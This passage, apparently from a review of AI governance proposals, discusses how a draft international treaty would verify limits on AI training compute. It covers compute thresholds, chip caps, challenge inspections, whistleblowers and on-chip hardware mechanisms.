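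The draft would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. One group of this size could therefore do some training that needed approval, but would take too long to reach the banned level. An operator could still try to link many such groups over the internet.

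If someone suspected a hidden site, the treaty's executive council could call a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Because the council would call inspections by consensus and its first members would be the United States and China, either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the information the treaty's technical body collects and letting each run its own verification.

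Ansari proposes a slower sequence that starts with domestic regulation using existing tools, moves to bilateral enforcement, and ends with a multilateral treaty using the most demanding hardware. This follows the history of nuclear agreements and would give institutions time to learn. However, Ansari expects the last stage to take six to eight years or more, and the draft treaty shows that states willing to accept intrusive inspections would not have to wait that long.

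Whistleblowers and staff interviews could also help early on. Baker and colleagues point out that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a violation on that scale would be hard to keep secret. As AI takes over more of this work, fewer people will be in a position to report a violation. These methods are therefore likely to be most effective at the start, while the hardware is still weak.

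Baker and colleagues see a similar order among types of hardware. Devices outside the chip suit the early years of an agreement, when a violation still takes a great deal of computing and verifiers can tolerate a wide margin of error. As violations come to require less computing, verifiers will need the greater precision that on-chip functions could offer. Because new chips take a long time to spread, designers would have to start on those functions years before verifiers needed them.
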